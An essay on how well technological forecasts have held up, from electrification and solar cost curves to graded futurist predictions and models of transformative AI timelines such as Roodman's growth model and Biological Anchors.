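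A forecaster who read the engineers would have learned more about the direction of change than about its speed. Dunn expected separate motors to reach small machines "soon", but 22 years later an engineer at General Electric was still recommending shared motors for many uses. The economic historian Paul David called this "technological presbyopia", meaning seeing the distant future clearly but the obstacles on the way poorly.

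Part of the 1929 miss may come from the wording of the question. A factory that gave every machine its own motor often needed five to seven times the motor capacity of one that used a shared motor, because each motor had to handle its machine's maximum load. Suppose two groups of machines do equal work, one with a shared 10-horsepower steam engine and the other with separate electric motors totalling 60 horsepower. The electric motors do half the work but make up 86% of the capacity. A forecaster who understood the transition well but was thinking about work done would have guessed too low.

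### Why the gains waited for redesigned factories

The corrected model failed in the 1920s because owners began to abandon equipment they had previously kept. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to them. The whole system turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory.

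Factories went through three arrangements of electric power, each using more motors than the last:

- **Line-shaft drive** replaced the steam engine with a large motor and left everything else in place. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way.
- **Group drive** gave each group of machines a motor and a shorter shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting.
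- **Unit drive** gave each machine its own motor and got rid of the shafts.

Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But energy was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so even a 25% saving lowered total costs by less than 1%. An owner with a working steam engine therefore had little reason to replace it.

The large gains came from removing the shafts. Managers could then put machines in the order of the work instead of in rows under a shaft. Cranes could use the space overhead, daylight could come in through the roof, and workers could control the speed of each machine more precisely. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers that their output had risen by 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. These manufacturers were enthusiasts describing their own factories, so the typical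 gain was probably smaller. But even a gain of a few per cent in output would have been worth more than all the coal that group drive saved.

Several things delayed unit drive even after engineers understood its advantages. Machine tool makers had designed their products for belts, and as late as 1928 a textbook described building the motor into the machine as only a trend. Electricity from utilities became widely available and much cheaper only in the 1910s. Getting the full benefit often required a new building, which few owners wanted while the old one still worked.

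The productivity figures fit this account. David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that output per hour in US manufacturing grew by 1.5% a year from 1899 to 1914 and by 5.1% a year from 1919 to 1929. Total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital together) grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year in the 1920s. The acceleration occurred in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

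Electrification wasn't the only possible common cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, so employers had new reasons to use labour carefully. Ford's assembly-line methods were also spreading. By the end of the 1930s, British factories were about as electrified as American ones, but total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, up from 0.6% before the war. David and Wright attribute part of the difference to education and labour relations. The British case supports the claim that electrification raised productivity, but a forecaster who knew only the share of electric motors would have badly misjudged the size of the gain.

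### A rule that could fail

"Transformations take time" is true of every transition and excludes almost nothing. A forecaster who wants to carry a lesson from electrification to another technology needs a version that evidence could contradict, such as this one:

*Output per hour will grow at its usual pace until the new technology provides half of the relevant capacity. It will then grow at least one percentage point a year faster for at least ten years.*

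An early surge, a short surge or no surge would each refute the rule. Electrification fits the rule only because the rule comes from it, so the rule has to be tested on another technology.

*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) measures the diffusion of computers by their share of the services that businesses got from all their durable equipment. That share was 0.56% in 1979, 4.9% in 1985, 13.8% in 1990 and 18.4% in 1992. If it had kept growing at its 1990–92 rate, it would have passed 50% in 1999.

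Solow joked about the missing productivity gains in 1987, when computers' share was still around a tenth or less. The rule implies that there should have been no surge yet, and output per hour did grow by only 0.83% a year from 1988 to 1996. This is weak support for the rule, because someone who thought computers were useless would have predicted the same thing.

Economists had two other explanations for Solow's paradox. One was that the statistics missed some of the gains, such as improvements in services or new products. David thought this was partly true but couldn't explain the slowdown in productivity growth since the 1960s. The economy's shift towards industries whose output is hard to measure accounted for only about 12% of the slowdown. The other explanation was that enthusiasts had oversold computers. David saw some truth in that too, since general-purpose machines and software full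 of unused features often did little to help with the specific tasks people had to do.

US labour productivity growth then accelerated, from 0.7% in 1994 and 1.1% in 1995 to about 2% in each of the next two years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It averaged 3.3% a year from 1998 to 2005, compared with 2.1% from 1947 to 2018, but had fallen to 2.2% by 2005. Fernald (2014), in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, found that the slowdown began before the recession and was concentrated in industries that produced information technology or used it intensively. He estimated that the underlying growth rate had returned to near its 1973–1995 pace.

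| Part of the rule | What happened with computing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Usual growth until the 50% mark, projected for 1999 | Growth rose in 1996 and was well above average by 1998 | Fails by one to three years |
| At least one point faster afterwards | 3.3% a year in 1998–2005, against 1.5% in 1994–97 | Passes |
| Lasts at least ten years | High growth lasted about eight years | Fails by about two years |

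Strictly, the rule failed. Both misses were narrow, and the order of events was right, with a long delay and then a surge, but any three-year margin should have been set before looking at the data. The choice of denominator also makes it easy to explain the failure away. Computers were never going to replace trucks and machine tools, so if their eventual share was 70% instead of 100%, the halfway mark was 35%, which they would have passed by 1997. The forecaster can write a looser rule now, but will need a third technology to test it.

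The causal part of the lesson was that gains depend on reorganisation. David cites studies of individual firms that at first found suspiciously high returns on computers. Most of the excess disappeared once researchers accounted for skilled workers, training and company reorganisation, which suggests that computers alone didn't produce the gains. But Anderson and Kliesen (2005) report a consensus among economists that the acceleration came from a faster fall in the price of computer chips. Both could be true, since cheaper chips would also make reorganisation more worthwhile. But if chip prices mainly explain the timing, the rule got the sequence roughly right for partly the wrong reason.

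### David's analogy as a forecast

David had tried to apply the lesson of electricity to computing before anyone knew how computing would turn out. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he compared his own time with 1900. In a passage quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, he points out that 1900 was about as long after Edison's first generating stations as 1990 was after the first microprocessor. Factories in 1900 had hardly begun to gain from electricity, so it was too early in 1990 to be disappointed by computers.

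Eight years later US productivity was growing by more than 3% a year. That was a success for David's argument, made when many economists took the missing gains as evidence against computers. But David had predicted less than people sometimes credit him with. In 2000 he wrote that the analogy didn't imply that a surge had to come, or when it would. He called himself a "cautious optimist" and thought a strong revival might well happen if firms and governments coordinated new technology with training and reorganisation.

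He was wise not to give a date, because the comparison would have put the computing surge too late. Adding 90 years to the factory surge of 1919–1929 gives 2009–2019, but the computing surge came about a decade earlier, and by 2014 Fernald was describing a return to slow growth. David and Wright also credit the 1920s with starting an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s, but computers started no such era in the 1990s.

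Even the closest numerical match between the two transitions was fragile. David found that the share of factory power supplied by motors driving individual machines and tools grew by 26.2% a year from 1899 to 1914, while computers' share of equipment services grew by 26.4% a year from 1979 to 1997. But the computer data ended in 1992, and the 1997 figure was a projection. From 1979 to 1992, the computer share grew by about 31% a year. David warned that such matches are usually coincidences.

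Because David gave no probability, nobody can score his forecast. An example with invented numbers shows roughly how much it should count as evidence for his account. Suppose someone in 1990 gave the account even odds of being right, and saw a 70% chance of a productivity revival by 2005 if it was right and a 40% chance if it was wrong. The revival would raise their confidence in the account from 50% to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.4), or 64%. This modest increase should be smaller still for someone who heard of the analogy only because it turned out well.

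## Testing forecasting methods on earlier technologies

Researchers can easily backtest a rule on dozens of technologies if it gives a number for every future year, which David's comparison of the dynamo with the computer does not. The largest of these backtests forecast product costs, because cost figures exist for many products and can be compared between them.

### Two rules for falling costs

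Gordon Moore, a former head of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters now use "Moore's law" more generally for the rule that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each year:

cost after t years = initial cost × e^(μt)

Here μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. For solar panels it has been about −0.10, a fall of roughly 10% a year.

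Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936 after studying aircraft production. Under Wright's law, cost depends on how many units manufacturers have ever made:

cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)

B and w are constants that differ between technologies. With w = 0.38, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 1 − 2^(−0.38), or 23%. The choice between the rules matters for policy because a government that wants cheap solar panels can get them sooner by buying more now if production itself brings costs down, but can only wait if costs fall with time alone.

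*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested both rules and four others on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. One of the four used annual production, to capture economies of scale, and the rest were variations on Wright's law. For each of a series of past dates, the researchers fitted every rule to the earlier data, forecast the later costs and recorded the errors.

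Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted the earlier data well but made such large errors on later data that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. Its extra flexibility had let it fit noise in the earlier data. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules, so accuracy depends more on the technology than on which of the better rules a forecaster picks.

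The two leading rules nearly tie because production usually grows by a fairly steady percentage each year. If cost falls and cumulative production rises at steady percentage rates, then cost also falls by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, and the data fit both laws. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, show this with figures for solar panels. On a logarithmic scale, cost fell by 0.121 a year and cumulative production rose by 0.318 a year. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.38, the same value they got for the exponent w by fitting Wright's law directly.

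In a backtest on 51 technologies, Lafond and colleagues supplied Wright's law with the true future production figures, which a real forecaster would have had to guess. Even so, its forecasts were only slightly better than those of Moore's law. Researchers therefore can't tell from past data on steadily growing industries whether buying more solar panels would make them cheaper. To find out, they need cases in which production changed abruptly for some outside reason, such as a war.

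### How large an error to expect

A forecast of a future cost isn't much use without a range. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide the range should be and tested the answer on 53 technologies. They treated cost as a random walk with drift. If *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost, then

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

where μ is the drift, meaning the average yearly change, and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. In this model the cost doesn't return to its old trend line after an unusual year. The trend continues from wherever the cost has ended up, so the forecast for τ years ahead is

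forecast of y_(t+τ) = y_t + μ̂τ

where μ̂ is the average yearly change over the last *m* changes in the data. This average depends only on the first and last costs in that period.

The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive each year, and after τ years their combined variance is K²τ. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies that mistake by τ, which adds K²τ²/m. The total is

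expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

If the forecaster also has to estimate K from the same data, the squared error measured in units of the estimated K is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which matters only for short records. Leaving that factor out, the formula gives these typical errors, in multiples of K:

| Years ahead (τ) | 5 past changes | 15 past changes | 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
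| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 5.7 |

A longer record reduces the error from estimating the drift but not the error from future shocks. Even with an endless record, the typical error ten years ahead would be √10 (about 3.2) times K.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made every forecast they could from just six years of data at a time, which gave 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implied, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted. One reason is that a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by carrying a fraction θ of each year's shock into the next, which changes the expected squared error to

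K² / (1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]

With θ at 0.63, the formula matched the errors well at nearly all horizons, but that value was chosen because it produced the match. The values estimated from the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25, which would have made the ranges too narrow. Adjusting one number to fit thousands of forecasts isn't serious overfitting, but it means the test of the ranges wasn't completely blind.

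### A ten-year forecast for solar panels

In 2013, solar panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. From 33 yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. Their method gives a central forecast for 2023 of

0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 10) = $0.30

The calculation of the range starts with τ + τ²/m, which is 10 + 100/33, or 13.0. The correction for runs of good and bad years raises this to 23.5, so the standard error on the logarithmic scale is 0.15 × √23.5, or 0.73. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so its ends are the central forecast divided and multiplied by e^(1.96 × 0.73), or about 4.2. The forecast for 2023 is $0.30, with a range from $0.07 to $1.26. Under this forecast, there is about an 8% chance that panels would cost more in 2023 than in 2013.

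A panel typically cost about $0.26 per watt in 2023, in 2020 dollars (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026, *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*). The figure would be a little lower in 2013 dollars, so the central forecast was somewhat too high, but it was good for ten years ahead. The outcome is a much weaker test of the forecast range, because the top of the range is 17 times the bottom and almost any plausible price would have fallen inside it.

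An earlier forecast by Nagy and colleagues is harder to score. Using data up to 2009, they expected electricity from home solar panels to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. Baumgärtner and Farmer's average for solar electricity in 2022 is 9.7 cents, above the central forecast but within the range. However, their average isn't specific to homes, where solar power costs more than at large plants, and it gives every country equal weight. A fair score would need the price of home solar electricity in 2020.

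### Where a single trend breaks down

In November 2026, Baumgärtner and Farmer still regarded Moore's and Wright's laws as the two best statistical methods for forecasting average costs. They report that renewable energy costs have typically fallen within the 95% intervals of forecasts made with Farmer and Lafond's method. Farmer co-wrote all four of these papers, so much of the testing comes from one research group, but it uses public data and a method that others can repeat.

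The 2026 paper also shows that extrapolating from a single cost trend can mislead. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of wind power, which has fallen for decades, into parts. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, haven't fallen. As turbines get cheaper, those other costs make up more of the total, so the total falls more slowly. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and never to fall much below $35, whereas a single curve fitted to past costs would keep falling towards zero. For solar, the panels and the other building costs have both fallen by about 12% a year, so they expect the decline to continue, to about $8 in 2050.

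Factories had a similar problem with electric power, because cheaper energy could reduce production costs only slightly. Anyone extrapolating a total should check whether some part of it has stopped improving. Forecasting the parts separately makes overfitting easy, because each part needs its own estimates. Baumgärtner and Farmer limited this risk by using one model for all countries rather than a separate one for each.

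Forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws should also start to diverge soon. At current growth rates, wind and solar would supply all of the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. The slowdown wouldn't affect costs under Moore's law, but under Wright's law they would fall more slowly, and solar power would cost $12 to $15 in 2050 instead of $8. The divergence may give researchers a better test of which law is right, although it is small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast.

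### Which technologies get a cost curve

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen, including nuclear power, crude oil, maize and petrol. They chose which to drop using each technology's whole record, including the years they later forecast. Someone forecasting nuclear costs in the 1960s couldn't have known to leave nuclear power out.

This is a form of hindsight leakage and probably makes the backtest look better than real forecasting would have been. A forecaster who saw a few years of falling costs would sometimes have been looking at a technology that was about to stall. Even among the technologies Farmer and Lafond kept, progress at the longest horizons was slightly slower than the forecasts implied. They report that their basic results weren't sensitive to which data they included, so the effect on the general pattern may be small,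 though it would be large for a particular technology that stalls.

About three quarters of the 53 that remained are chemicals or metals, and many of those records come from a single book published in 1972. Prices of related chemicals are likely to move together, so the sample probably contains fewer than 53 independent cases. Lafond and colleagues took their data from published studies of falling costs and warn of a strong sample bias. Technologies that were abandoned early seldom leave a cost record long enough to include.

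A cost record also needs a unit that stays the same. A kilowatt-hour is the same product today as it was in 1960, but televisions have changed. Farmer and Lafond included televisions without adjusting for better pictures because correcting all their data would have taken too much work. The problem is worse for AI, since the price of a million words of output is a poor guide to progress if the words are far more useful than they were a year earlier.

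### Forecasts that people published

Backtests of rules show what a forecaster could have predicted, but measuring how well people did in practice requires grading their old forecasts. Open Philanthropy commissioned the largest of the studies discussed here, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). It covers 769 forecasts of ten years or more, drawn from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The documents include *Limits to Growth*, two NASA reports and several studies by United Nations agencies. Mullins's team could verify 435 of the forecasts and analysed 423.

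A forecast counted as a success if its predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. If a forecast gave a range of dates, the event had to happen within that range.

| Method | Forecasts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 78 | 38 | 49% |
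| Qualitative trend analysis | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Models | 107 | 41 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 128 | 40 | 31% |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 10 | 17% |

Two other methods had fewer than ten forecasts each. Mullins concludes that forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, and that every method did better than guessing. Quantitative methods also did best in her team's earlier study of technology forecasts.

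But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one document, a 1964 RAND Corporation report that covered some very ambitious developments, such as general immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases. Many of the trend forecasts were about city sizes, which change slowly. The comparison is therefore partly between easy and hard questions. Success rates also varied widely within a single method. Among documents that used quantitative trends, NASA's *Outlook for Space* got 68% of its forecasts right, while a United Nations report on agriculture got 20% right.

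The claim that every method beat guessing rests on a statistical test that ran in the wrong direction. Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time, then tested whether each method did significantly worse than that. None did, and Mullins took this as evidence that all of them did better. But expert opinion succeeded only 17% of the time, below the estimated rate for guessing. The conclusion holds for the other four methods in the table. For example, 38 of the 78 quantitative trend forecasts succeeded, and guessing would have produced about 16 successes.

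Even the 21% figure depends on an assumption that a guessed event was equally likely to happen in any year of a 59-year period. The success window also gets wider with the length of the forecast, from three years either way for a ten-year forecast to nine years for a thirty-year one. Longer forecasts are therefore easier to get right by luck, as Mullins's own figures show:

| Length of forecast | Actual success rate | Success rate of a random guess |
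|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 34% | 13–22% |
| Over 20 years | 37% | 23–38% |

The study found no difference in accuracy between these groups. But the ten-year forecasts did almost three times as well as guessing, while those over 20 years did at most a little better than guessing. This result is more discouraging for anyone forecasting transformative AI decades ahead than the one in the study's summary.

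Mullins also reports that forecasters were as likely to predict events too early as too late. She could calculate this only for the 236 of 423 events that had happened. The rest include events that forecasters had expected decades ago and that still hadn't occurred, so leaving them out hides the worst cases of excessive optimism. Only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts had come true, whether early, late or on time. Those 19 events arrived on average six years earlier than predicted, which makes the experts look too cautious, but the other 39 could show the opposite.

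### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, reviewed this kind of evidence for Open Philanthropy and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from it. Many forecasts are too vague to grade. For example, a 1964 forecast said that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A chess program might meet that description, or it might require a machine that could do most kinds of intellectual work. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check, because nobody published the relevant figure for the right year. Mullins's team left more than 300 forecasts unverified, and about four in ten of those they verified needed at least moderate interpretation.

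The forecasters also seldom gave probabilities, so a hit rate doesn't show whether they were calibrated. For example, a 2002 evaluation judged about 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, accurate. If Kahn and Wiener had meant each forecast as a 45% chance, they would have been perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25. Muehlhauser read them as 90–95% confident, which gives a score between 0.45 and 0.50, far worse than answering 50% every time. Mullins's team judged 12 of 32 forecasts from the same book (38%) successful.

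Muehlhauser also complains that most studies don't compare the forecasts with a simple alternative, such as a straight-line extrapolation made at the time, and he didn't find Mullins's random guesses a convincing substitute. He adds that forecasters had little reason to try hard, because nobody planned to check their answers. The studies weren't experiments, so they can't show that a method caused the better results. Someone forecasting today may also have had training that people in 1967 lacked. Muehlhauser found many of the same flaws in the other large evaluations he identified, including Kott and Perconti's evaluation of military technology forecasts.

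These are good reasons to doubt comparisons between methods, but some of the problems can be fixed. A researcher who still has the old data can calculate the missing straight-line forecast now. The researcher could, for example, extend the twenty years of growth before each population forecast and check whether the extension or the original forecast came closer to the actual population. A method that can't beat the extension adds little, whatever its hit rate.

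### Grading three science-fiction writers

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, asked Arb Research to grade the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky had argued that AI could make this century the most important in history, and critics replied that past futurists had a poor record. He wanted to know whether people who think about distant technology get anything right. All three writers are famous for their stories, so choosing them didn't mean selecting people known for accurate predictions.

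Arb's researchers, who included Sage's co-founder Misha Yagudin, collected about a third of the three writers' non-fiction. They picked out the predictions and graded each one as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, gives the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead:

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Correct, leaving out ambiguous |
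|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would study documents and read books on a phone screen. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke correctly expected that satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth, but in 1949 he predicted robot explorers all over Mars by 1983. Karnofsky considers Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. He thinks they did about as well as a thoughtful person might at most things, and that today's AI forecasters, who put in much more work, should do better. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) likewise judged the writers neither great nor terrible.

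A hit rate of nearly half means little unless the predictions were hard. Several of Heinlein's correct predictions were that impossible things, such as time travel, wouldn't happen. Arb therefore rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something people already knew, to 5, for something that no trend pointed to. On predictions rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, Clarke got 14 right and 10 wrong, and Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong.

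To give these ratings, someone in 2022 had to judge how surprising an idea would have seemed in 1964. Fischhoff's students couldn't set aside what they knew about a war in Nepal, and there is no reason to think graders can set aside their experience with smartphones. Graders may underestimate how difficult a correct prediction was because it now seems obvious. This may have happened with Clarke's prediction about contacting friends anywhere, which Arb first rated as difficult and later lowered to a 3. Karnofsky disagreed with the change. Graders could reduce the problem by searching magazines from the time for other people making the same prediction and counting them.

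Other graders have been far harsher. One reviewed Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and concluded that all had poor records, putting Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%. By contrast, Karnofsky cites a 2013 project that found about as many of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 to be true or weakly true as false or weakly false. Among his predictions for 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. The graders didn't all assess the same predictions, but some of the gap probably comes from how generously they read vague sentences.

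The harsher assessment also found that people with deep knowledge of one industry, such as Microsoft's early leaders, did much better than futurists who applied one big idea to everything. This fits Tetlock's results on hedgehogs and foxes. But the grader chose the successful people from memory, so their success was partly why they were included. A proper test of the explanation would need a list of industry insiders from the time, including those who were confidently wrong.

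The most important gap in Arb's results for AI timelines is that most of the predictions had no clear date. Arb usually assigned these predictions the average horizon of the same writer's dated ones. The results are therefore much better evidence of whether the writers knew what kinds of technology were coming than of whether they knew when. Only 18 predictions were difficult, purely technological, clearly dated and clear enough to grade, which is too few to support a claim about anyone's skill at predicting dates. Of those 18, 11 were correct.

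### Experts and trend lines on energy costs

Mullins's experts and trend analysts mostly answered different questions. Energy costs allow a closer comparison, because experts and modellers have forecast costs for technologies whose past costs can also be extrapolated with a simple rule.

Farmer and Lafond report that expert forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Many climate studies use integrated assessment models, which are large computer models of the economy, energy and climate. Their builders made the opposite error, long expecting solar and wind power to stay much more expensive than they did, while forecasts based on past cost trends did well.

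Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their own forecasts with about 570 scenarios from 13 of these models. For solar, 85% of the scenarios projected a higher cost than their central forecast, and some projected less solar capacity in 2040 than the world already has. The cause seems to be that many scenarios started from an outdated cost. After Baumgärtner and Farmer corrected the starting costs, most of the scenarios agreed well with their central forecast, so a forecast can be wrong even when its assumed rate of progress is reasonable.

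These cases favour trend lines, but they don't show that experts have nothing to add. Solar power is the best-known success of cost extrapolation, but people chose it as an example after it succeeded. Extrapolation would not have predicted the rise in nuclear costs before it began, though later forecasts would have reflected it. The wind forecast depended on someone noticing that turbines and installation were following different trends. Farmer and Lafond recommend using both methods side by side. A forecaster could sensibly start from the trend, ask the expert for a specific reason why it should change, and check that reason later.

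### From a cost to a date

Forecasters of transformative AI mostly want to know when something will happen, and cost curves are a rather indirect way to find out. In the solar example, the standard error after ten years was 0.73 on the logarithmic scale, or about seven years of progress at a drift of 0.10 a year. So even someone who knew the exact price at which a country would switch to solar panels could predict the date of the switch only within a wide range.

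Usually nobody knows the threshold either. Suppose a forecaster believes that transformative AI will arrive when a certain amount of computing becomes affordable, but is unsure of the amount by a factor of 1,000. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year, a logarithmic rate of 0.50. If computing kept getting cheaper at that rate, a factor of 1,000 would take ln(1,000)/0.50, or about 14 years. The forecaster's dates would span those 14 years even with a perfect forecast of the cost of computing. Backtesting Moore's law cannot narrow that span, because it comes from not knowing how much computing transformative AI needs.

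The transition may also not depend on reaching a particular price. A manufacturer in 1900 who could forecast electricity prices perfectly would still have had to guess when factories would be redesigned around separate motors. The published forecasts that Mullins graded were closer to this kind of question, and about a third of them came true within generous limits.

A forecaster can still use a cost curve for the part of the problem it fits. It helps to make separate estimates, each with a range, of the future cost of computing, the amount of computing needed, and the delay before people use the result. The forecaster can score the cost estimate within a year or two and correct it if it was wrong, without waiting to see whether transformative AI arrives on the predicted date.

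## Testing AI timeline models against the record

Some models go beyond cost curves and give a date for transformative AI. Nobody can score those dates yet, but the models also imply values for recorded quantities, such as world output, computing power and the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. People have checked three well-known models against these records and found something wrong with each.

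### World output since 10,000 BCE

David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wanted to know what the whole history of economic growth implies about this century. For *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), he assembled estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In 1990 dollars, annual output rose from $1.6 billion (four million people living on $400 each) to $73.6 trillion.

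If growth had been exponential, output would have doubled at regular intervals. Instead, the doublings sped up as the economy got larger. The earliest probably took thousands of years, and the latest took from 2000 to 2019. A simple equation with this property makes the growth rate depend on output, Y:

growth rate = s × Y^B

where s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, output becomes infinite at a finite date, t_c:

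Y = [sB(t_c − t)]^(−1/B)

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted this equation to world population and announced, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The growth rate instead peaked in 1968 and has since halved.

Roodman's version adds a constant drift and random shocks. The effects of a shock persist, so a plague or an early invention can move the later path by centuries. He chose the constants that made each observation most probable given the one before, and in his preferred version B was 0.55. Without drift and shocks, each doubling of output would then raise the growth rate by about 46%. Starting from 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years for uncertainty in the fit. Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite, but he takes the result as a sign that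 the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could speed up enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse.

When Roodman simulated 10,000 alternative histories from 10,000 BCE, actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. This fit is less impressive than it looks, because he had fitted the model to the same history he was comparing it with. The simulated histories also vary so much that staying near the middle isn't a demanding standard. In a sample of twenty, one takes off before 3000 BCE and others still haven't by 5000 CE.

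Roodman therefore ran a stricter test, which he explains in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020). For each observation from 1600 onwards, he refitted the model to the earlier data only, simulated paths up to that date, and recorded where actual output fell among them. For 1820, he used data up to 1700, and actual output was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. If the model were right, the 14 percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the chance of three in a row above 90 would be about 1%. The percentiles for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above 90, and those since 1990 were all low.

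Roodman's model underestimated growth during the industrial revolution, even after he had given it the figures for 1820, and has overestimated growth in recent decades. The recent errors matter more for the forecast. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median date for infinite output was 2031. Adding data through 2019 moved it to 2047. Using another economist's estimates of early output, with data up to 2000, gave 2022, which has already passed.

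The forecast also implies growth rates that anyone can check before 2047. A smooth curve with B at 0.55 that becomes infinite in 2047 would double world output between 2019 and 2028, which requires growth of about 8% a year. Output grew by an average of 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019.

Even the stricter test wasn't blind, because Roodman chose an equation for accelerating growth knowing that growth had accelerated, and the early output figures are modern reconstructions. Errors in those figures probably matter much less than the choice of equation. When he moved all the observations up or down by their estimated uncertainty, which is largest for the oldest, the median date changed by only three or four years.

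In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a colleague of Roodman's discusses the rival models they find most plausible. New ideas get harder to find in these models, so steady growth requires an exponentially growing population. The models are consistent with the lack of acceleration since 1880, but they also allow growth to accelerate if more output leads to more people, as it did for most of history. AI systems that could do researchers' work might restore that feedback, because a richer economy could build more of them. Someone can therefore accept that growth has been steady for over a century and still expect AI to speed it up. Data on past output can't settle whether AI will be able to do researchers' work.

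### What Biological Anchors got wrong

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, known as Biological Anchors, starts from computing power instead of output. It estimates how many arithmetic operations it would take to train a transformative AI model with 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford that much computation.

Nobody knew the required amount, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarises her six estimates, or "anchors":

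| Anchor | What it assumes training will take | Typical number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain does by age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
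| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after weeks or years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six were too low. To work out when developers could afford these amounts, she projected trends in spending on training, the price of computing, and algorithmic progress, meaning methods that achieve the same result with less computation. Her combined estimate was an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052.

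Six years later, the blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) compared the projected trends with the actual ones. The key measure is effective compute, the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Cotra had expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Physical computation alone grew 3.6-fold a year, the rate she had expected for effective compute.

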